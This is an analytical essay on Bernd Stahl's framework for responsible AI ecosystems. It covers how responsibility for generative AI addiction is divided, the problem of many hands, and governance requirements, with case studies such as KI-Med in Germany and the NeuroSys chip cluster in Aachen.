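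Stahl explained the argument to general readers in *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, June 2026). Governments can require labels, restrict advertising, apply liability law and pay for research. Researchers supply the evidence, and user or patient groups can support their members and warn of problems early. But the companies that develop and own the technology have the most important role. They hold the data that would show which features encourage or reduce addiction, and they profit when people use their products more.

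Users bear a smaller share of the responsibility. They should try to control their own harmful behaviour, but Stahl says that appeals to moderation have not been enough with other addictions. People know the dangers of smoking and drinking, yet societies still rely on age limits and advertising restrictions.

The science on whether generative AI is addictive is less settled than the division of labour. No medical body formally recognises it as addictive, and some researchers prefer the term "problematic use". The paper's abstract describes the evidence as "preliminary", whereas the article says that Stahl's team sees "strong evidence" of addictive properties. If the evidence turns out to be weak, companies will have less to answer for, but they would still have a reason to release data because outsiders need it to assess whether generative AI is addictive.

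This work improves on the 2023 paper because it identifies who should do most, and why. Knowledge, control and profit are sensible grounds for giving one party a larger share of responsibility. They also show where one party's duties depend on another's. Researchers can't do their part properly if companies withhold data, so a government that wants good evidence may have to require access. Stahl's preferred model is the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, a treaty process that brought governments, health bodies, researchers and civil society together to weigh evidence and agree on common rules.

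### The problem of many hands

Stahl complains in the same article that, with AI addiction, "everybody assumes it is someone else's problem". Critics could say the same about any scheme that spreads responsibility widely. When many people contribute to a harm, it becomes hard to hold any of them to account, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum identified it as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers, along with bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. An ecosystem involves more contributors than a single firm, and talk of shared responsibility could make it easier for each of them to deny their own.

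Stahl replies that his approach does not remove any existing responsibilities. The programmer is still responsible for the quality of the code, and the company is still responsible for what happens when the systems it employs are used as intended. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that each person's share shrinks as more people join in. When two people commit a robbery together, for example, neither person's blame is halved.

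The reply works less well in two other situations. The first is unintended use, which Stahl's sentence about companies doesn't cover, though it is to be expected with machines as malleable as computers. The second is the nurse's case, in which everybody did their duty and the harm happened anyway. Keeping the existing duties in force doesn't help her, because nobody broke them. The coordination between them failed, and if everyone in general is responsible for coordination, the problem of many hands returns at the higher level.

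Stahl recognizes at least part of this difficulty. At the end of the 2023 paper, he asks whether a responsible ecosystem needs its own subject of responsibility, but leaves the question open. This subject would be "someone or something" that people can hold responsible for the ecosystem's consequences. He has already ruled out the ecosystem itself, so the subject would have to be a member or a new body. In other work, he suggests a regulator as the central node.

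It would be unfair to make such a body answer for every consequence, because Stahl's conditions require a responsible subject to have the power to change things, and no regulator can control every developer, bank and customer. But it could reasonably answer for whether the duties connect. In the nurse's case, the regulator would not be to blame for the biased score, but it would have to explain to the legislature why banks did not have to tell the company that could correct the software when they reversed a refusal.

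## How would an AI ecosystem be governed, and has it been tried?

In *AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing*, a chapter of his book, Stahl (2021) says that anyone who wants to shape an AI ecosystem needs a clear boundary, knowledge that its members can use, and governance that can adapt. A regulator who had to connect everyone's duties would similarly need to know whose duties to connect, understand the technology and its possible harms, and be able to correct mistakes. Stahl's 2022 paper on responsible innovation ecosystems repeats his requirements, with more examples of how to meet them.

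### Drawing the boundary

The delimitation of an AI ecosystem, meaning where its boundary lies, should cover place, technology, use and purpose. The boundary usually follows a jurisdiction. For example, the EU can set rules for everyone who sells AI within its borders, and can limit a rule to one sector, such as healthcare. Stahl thinks geography alone is too crude because AI technologies and the concerns they raise differ so much.

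The main difficulty is that AI research and many of the largest companies are global. A European regulator can fine an American developer for what it sells in Europe, but has little influence over the developer's research at home. Stahl offers no solution and asks only that lawmakers be open about the mismatch, so that nobody expects too much of regional rules.

Any boundary around an AI ecosystem also leaves out something that matters. Liability rules affect which AI products companies are willing to sell, but lawyers who specialise in liability may know little about AI. Decisions about electricity and data networks affect how much computing AI developers can use, but the people who make those decisions may not belong to the ecosystem.

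A narrow boundary makes success more likely. For example, a rule about biased training data has a clear target, and researchers already know much about the problem. But it would do little about unemployment or the concentration of wealth. People who draw the boundary are therefore partly choosing which problems to leave unaddressed, and a company that helps draw it has an obvious interest in that choice.

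### Knowledge that members can use

An ecosystem's members need to understand the technology, the ethical issues, and the procedures for dealing with those issues. In a hospital, for example, an engineer may know how often diagnostic software misses a tumour, and an ethicist may suspect that it misses more tumours in some groups of patients. Somebody also has to know how to organise a test with those patients, and who can withdraw the software if it fails the test.

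Much of the procedural knowledge comes from RRI's four activities. A hospital considering buying the software would anticipate by asking, say, whether its radiologists might lose skills they need when the software breaks down. Anticipating differs from predicting, which Stahl considers close to impossible. The hospital would reflect on its own assumptions, such as that a faster diagnosis is always better. It would engage by listening to patients and radiologists before signing a contract, and it would act by changing the contract or refusing to sign.

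Stahl calls an innovation ecosystem responsible if it helps its members to do these things, which depends on how the members deal with one another. The hospital can't reflect properly on software if the developer keeps the test results secret, and a small developer can't consult patients if no hospital will introduce it to them. Consultation doesn't guarantee agreement either, as decades of argument over nuclear energy and genetically modified crops have shown.

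One instrument is an impact assessment, done before people build or use a system. Governments have long required environmental impact assessments, and companies do similar ones for privacy. In 2022 Stahl knew of several candidate methods for assessing AI but thought the field still lacked methods tailored to particular techniques.

The assessments are still hard to do. In December 2025 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency published a report on the difficulties of assessing the risks AI poses to fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The agency had interviewed 38 suppliers, users and experts in five countries, who worked in sensitive areas such as asylum, education and law enforcement.

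### Changing course, and knowing when to

Stahl wants what Stefan Kuhlmann and other innovation researchers call "tentative governance". Under this approach, rule-makers treat their rules as trials, set time limits on them, learn from the results and reverse them if necessary. They also work with existing laws and authorities. A regulator could, for instance, approve a diagnostic tool for two years and renew the approval only if hospitals had reported good results. The EU AI Act allows a modest degree of this flexibility, since the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law.

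But a regulator has to notice that a rule is failing before reversing it. If the goal is human flourishing, the regulator has to measure it, and Stahl admits that there is no agreed way to do so for AI. He discusses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who listed ten capabilities that people need to flourish, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Economists who tried to measure these capabilities found that their models could capture only some obstacles to flourishing.

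Stahl suggests starting from existing measures: the UN's Human Development Index, its Sustainable Development Goals, or human rights. He thinks it plausible that people could easily tailor the index to AI. This seems optimistic, because the index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person for a whole country and could hardly show whether one hospital's software had helped anyone. Human rights look more useful to a regulator, who can check whether a rejected loan applicant got a reason and a chance to appeal. But people need more than respect for their rights in order to flourish.

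Stahl expects any measure to be imperfect and to cause disagreement, but he still wants some because decision-makers are used to acting on measurements. That is a fair reason, though the same habit can lead organisations to raise their scores without making anyone's life better.

### Six recommendations and a central body

The book's six recommendations put these requirements into practice. Stahl asks people who intervene to specify which technologies they mean. He wants research funders to treat ethics as part of scientific excellence, so that a technically brilliant proposal could lose its funding if it ignored foreseeable harm. He also recommends measuring flourishing, spreading knowledge of AI's benefits and risks (for example, with product labels like those for energy use), and consulting the people whom AI affects. Finally, he recommends defining the ecosystem's "central node", meaning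 who is responsible for making all this happen.

His main model for this node is the Office for Responsible Technology that Doteveryone, a British non-profit, proposed in 2018. The office would lend expertise to existing regulators, such as those for finance and data protection, rather than regulate AI itself. It would also consult the public and make sure people could obtain redress. Stahl fears that a single body with all these tasks would become bureaucratic, but he is certain that governments need something like it. He also wants each organisation to have a "digital officer", modelled on the data protection officers that EU law requires many organisations to appoint. The organisation pays this officer, but the law defines the officer's duties.

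There was a similar debate about the EU as a whole. The Commission preferred to strengthen the network of existing regulators, while the European Parliament proposed a new agency. Stahl's book takes no firm side, but his project, SHERPA, argued in *A European Agency for AI* (2020) that regulation was fragmented and asked for a central, independent body. This body would propose changes to the law, identify "red lines" for AI, advise national authorities and run a system of risk alerts. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) took up the idea again in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, while the EU was debating the AI Act.

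Digital SME, an association of small technology firms, reported in *The case for an EU AI Agency* that the Act's two lead negotiators in Parliament later asked for an independent AI Office with its own staff and funding. The EU now has an AI Office, but it is part of the Commission, and a separate board represents the member states. The EU therefore has something like the central node that Stahl's project wanted, but not an independent one.

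### What a small company can do

According to Stahl, nobody needs to wait for a regulator. In the 2022 paper, he gives the example of a small company in an AI ecosystem. The company should first recognise that its work has social and ethical consequences. It can then do an impact assessment, build ethics into its design process, train its employees or appoint an AI ethics officer. It can also improve the ecosystem by sharing what it has learned, helping to write technical standards and being open with regulators. Stahl warns that if there is an ethics officer, everyone else may decide that ethics is no longer their job.

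Much of this depends on other people. Suppose the company has fifteen employees and sells software that sorts patients' messages to their doctors by urgency. It builds the software on a large developer's language model. The company can test whether the software underrates the urgency of messages in poor English, and can warn doctors if it does. But it can't retrain the model, and the developer may change it without asking. The company needs doctors to report mistakes, a standard for how much testing is enough, and a regulator who holds competitors to the same standard so that they can't charge less by skipping the tests.

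So Stahl is right that a small company can start by itself, but most of the steps it can take cost it money, and others would have to take the steps that would make responsible conduct profitable.

### A medical AI ecosystem in northern Germany

Stahl called his 2022 proposal purely conceptual, but he has since helped compare it with a real case. In *Towards trustworthy medical AI ecosystems*, Herzog, Blank and Stahl (2024) propose how to govern such an ecosystem and then examine KI-Med, a network in northern Germany that turns AI research into medical products.

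Their proposal starts from two reasons to trust someone. A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor is reliable, or because the doctor seems to share the patient's goals. Technology has no goals, so the second kind of trust has to be trust in the people behind it. The three authors therefore want companies to report their values and business models as well as their products' performance. They also want a shared store of ethical expertise, a representative ethics board, and auditors from outside the ecosystem.

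KI-Med grew out of a publicly funded consortium of nine projects, which typically paired a research group with a company. The consortium offered them support with collaboration, technology, regulation and responsible innovation. The responsible-innovation team wrote an introduction to ethical issues for developers, surveyed technical solutions to ethical and regulatory problems, and studied what the developers knew and wanted.

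The team also tried out a "responsibility-by-design" standard with one of the nine projects. Under the standard, developers agree on an ethical vision for their product and plan how to deal with the problems they foresee. Herzog and colleagues report that the process encouraged the developers to think about ethics and helped them plan for the resources they would need.

They also judged incentives to use the ethical support to be "gravely underdeveloped", and the projects were free to ignore it. The team couldn't afford its planned research on what patients and doctors wanted. Project leaders had chosen the consortium's values from the top down. Nobody could guarantee money for the support after the original grant ended.

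This diagnosis is useful, but it is a weak test. The authors compare KI-Med with their own list of what a good ecosystem needs, and Herzog and Blank had also co-written a separate study of the trial with developers. The authors don't measure whether patients trusted the products more or had better reason to, and they say that many of their proposals have no empirical basis. The case does support Stahl's view that knowledge is not enough, since KI-Med offered ethical expertise but gave people little reason to use it.

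### Brain-inspired chips in Aachen

In 2023 two other researchers, Mareike Smolka and Stefan Böschen, went further in trying to put ecosystem governance into practice. They proposed but did not test an adaptation of a method called Socio-Technical Integration Research. Usually, a social scientist using this method joins a laboratory and asks the researchers about the social side of their everyday technical decisions. Smolka and Böschen wanted people throughout an ecosystem to learn to question one another in this way.

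Neudert, Smolka and Böschen (2024), in *Towards transformative innovation ecosystems*, describe how they and their colleagues began similar work in NeuroSys, a research cluster in Aachen. Its members, including universities, companies and the city, develop computer chips modelled on the brain, which they expect to run AI with less energy. Ethicists in the cluster held workshops with the engineers. The social scientists interviewed members about the futures they hoped for and turned the answers into scenarios at a workshop. They then refined the scenarios with experts and used them at a later event to plan the cluster's strategy.

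The cluster included the scenarios in its vision statement and its application for more funding. Researchers also added studies of the chips' environmental impact over their whole life, but the workshops may not have prompted them, since Neudert and colleagues attribute the studies to public and academic concern about chip factories. They report no measurements of how the workshops changed anyone's decisions.

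Their account of the cluster's conflicts is more informative. Everyone supported "sustainable computing", but some members took it to mean only chips that use less energy. Others pointed out that cheaper computing can lead people to use more of it, and wanted broader changes. Companies tended to resist these because they might have to pay for environmental damage that they now leave to others. No member had taken on coordinating the whole cluster, so it lacked the central node that Stahl recommends. The funding scheme requires the private share of the money to rise from 20% to 35% and then 50% over three phases. The authors worry that a dominant company could push the ethical aims aside.

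### Small firms, and a comparison of two countries

Stahl also led RAISE, a project on how small firms can use generative AI responsibly, which ran from December 2023 to May 2025. According to RAI UK's *RAISE*, his team held workshops with firms in Britain and several African countries, in fields including health, journalism and finance. It also wrote 12 case studies and used what it learned to draft guidelines. The team started from the view that small firms usually lack specialists in responsible AI. By that standard, the company in Stahl's 2022 example seems better equipped than most small firms.

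RAI UK, which funded the project, reports a "measurable" impact but offers only anecdotes. One firm wrote a privacy policy and terms of use after working with the team. Trilateral Research, a consultancy, used the findings in its advice to clients and its own policy on generative AI, but as a project partner it had more reason than most to adopt them. RAISE provides some evidence that tailored advice can change what a small firm does. It provides little evidence about ecosystems, because the team advised individual firms and did not try to change their relations with suppliers or regulators.

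Stahl is a partner in ROSALIE, a German-British project that is closer to the central question. It began in 2025 and compares how people in the two countries' AI ecosystems understand, assign and carry out responsibility. According to DFG's *RespOnSible ArtificiaL Intelligence Ecosystems*, the researchers plan to interview 15 experts in each country, hold three focus groups and study five organisations in each country. The comparison could show whether different laws and institutions lead to different habits of responsibility. But it studies ecosystems as they are, so it can't show directly whether Stahl's requirements would improve them.

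### Are the requirements too general?

One could object that the three requirements rule out almost nothing. Hardly anyone opposes clear boundaries, knowledge or flexible rules. An online gambling industry could meet all three requirements, since its licences define it clearly, its members know a lot about addiction, and it adapts quickly.

Stahl replies that the requirements are necessary but very unlikely to be sufficient, and that his recommendations are not ready-made solutions. He would also ask the gambling industry to state its purpose and show that this purpose serves human flourishing. His defence is reasonable because a checklist can be useful without being complete. The requirements do count against some real practices, such as a company's vague pledge to use AI responsibly.

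It is less clear that all three are necessary, because some good rules are meant to be permanent. The EU AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, and supporters of the ban presumably don't regard it as an experiment. SHERPA's proposed agency would also have had the job of identifying red lines, which are hard to reconcile with tentative governance. Stahl could answer that a parliament can always repeal a mistaken ban, but nearly every law is reversible in that sense, so the requirement would rule out very little.

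Conflicts between strong and weak members are a bigger problem. Stahl expects conflict and thinks open disagreement is often better than a forced consensus. He warns that particular interests may hijack consultations, and leaves much of the decision to democratic politics. None of this settles what a regulator should do when a large developer and a patients' group want different things. The requirements may even favour the developer, which has the most technical knowledge, can send someone to every consultation, and can lobby each time a rule comes up for review.

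A remedy would have to give weaker members some actual power. Neudert and colleagues suggest mixing sources of funding and making sure every member has enough resources, but largely leave power to future research. They also describe a company that has gone further, a Welsh designer of hydrogen cars called Riversimple. Six "custodians" appoint its managers and represent the environment, users, staff, neighbours, investors and partners, so the investors can't outvote the rest. Riversimple dates from 2001, and by 2024 there were no reports that it had begun volume production.
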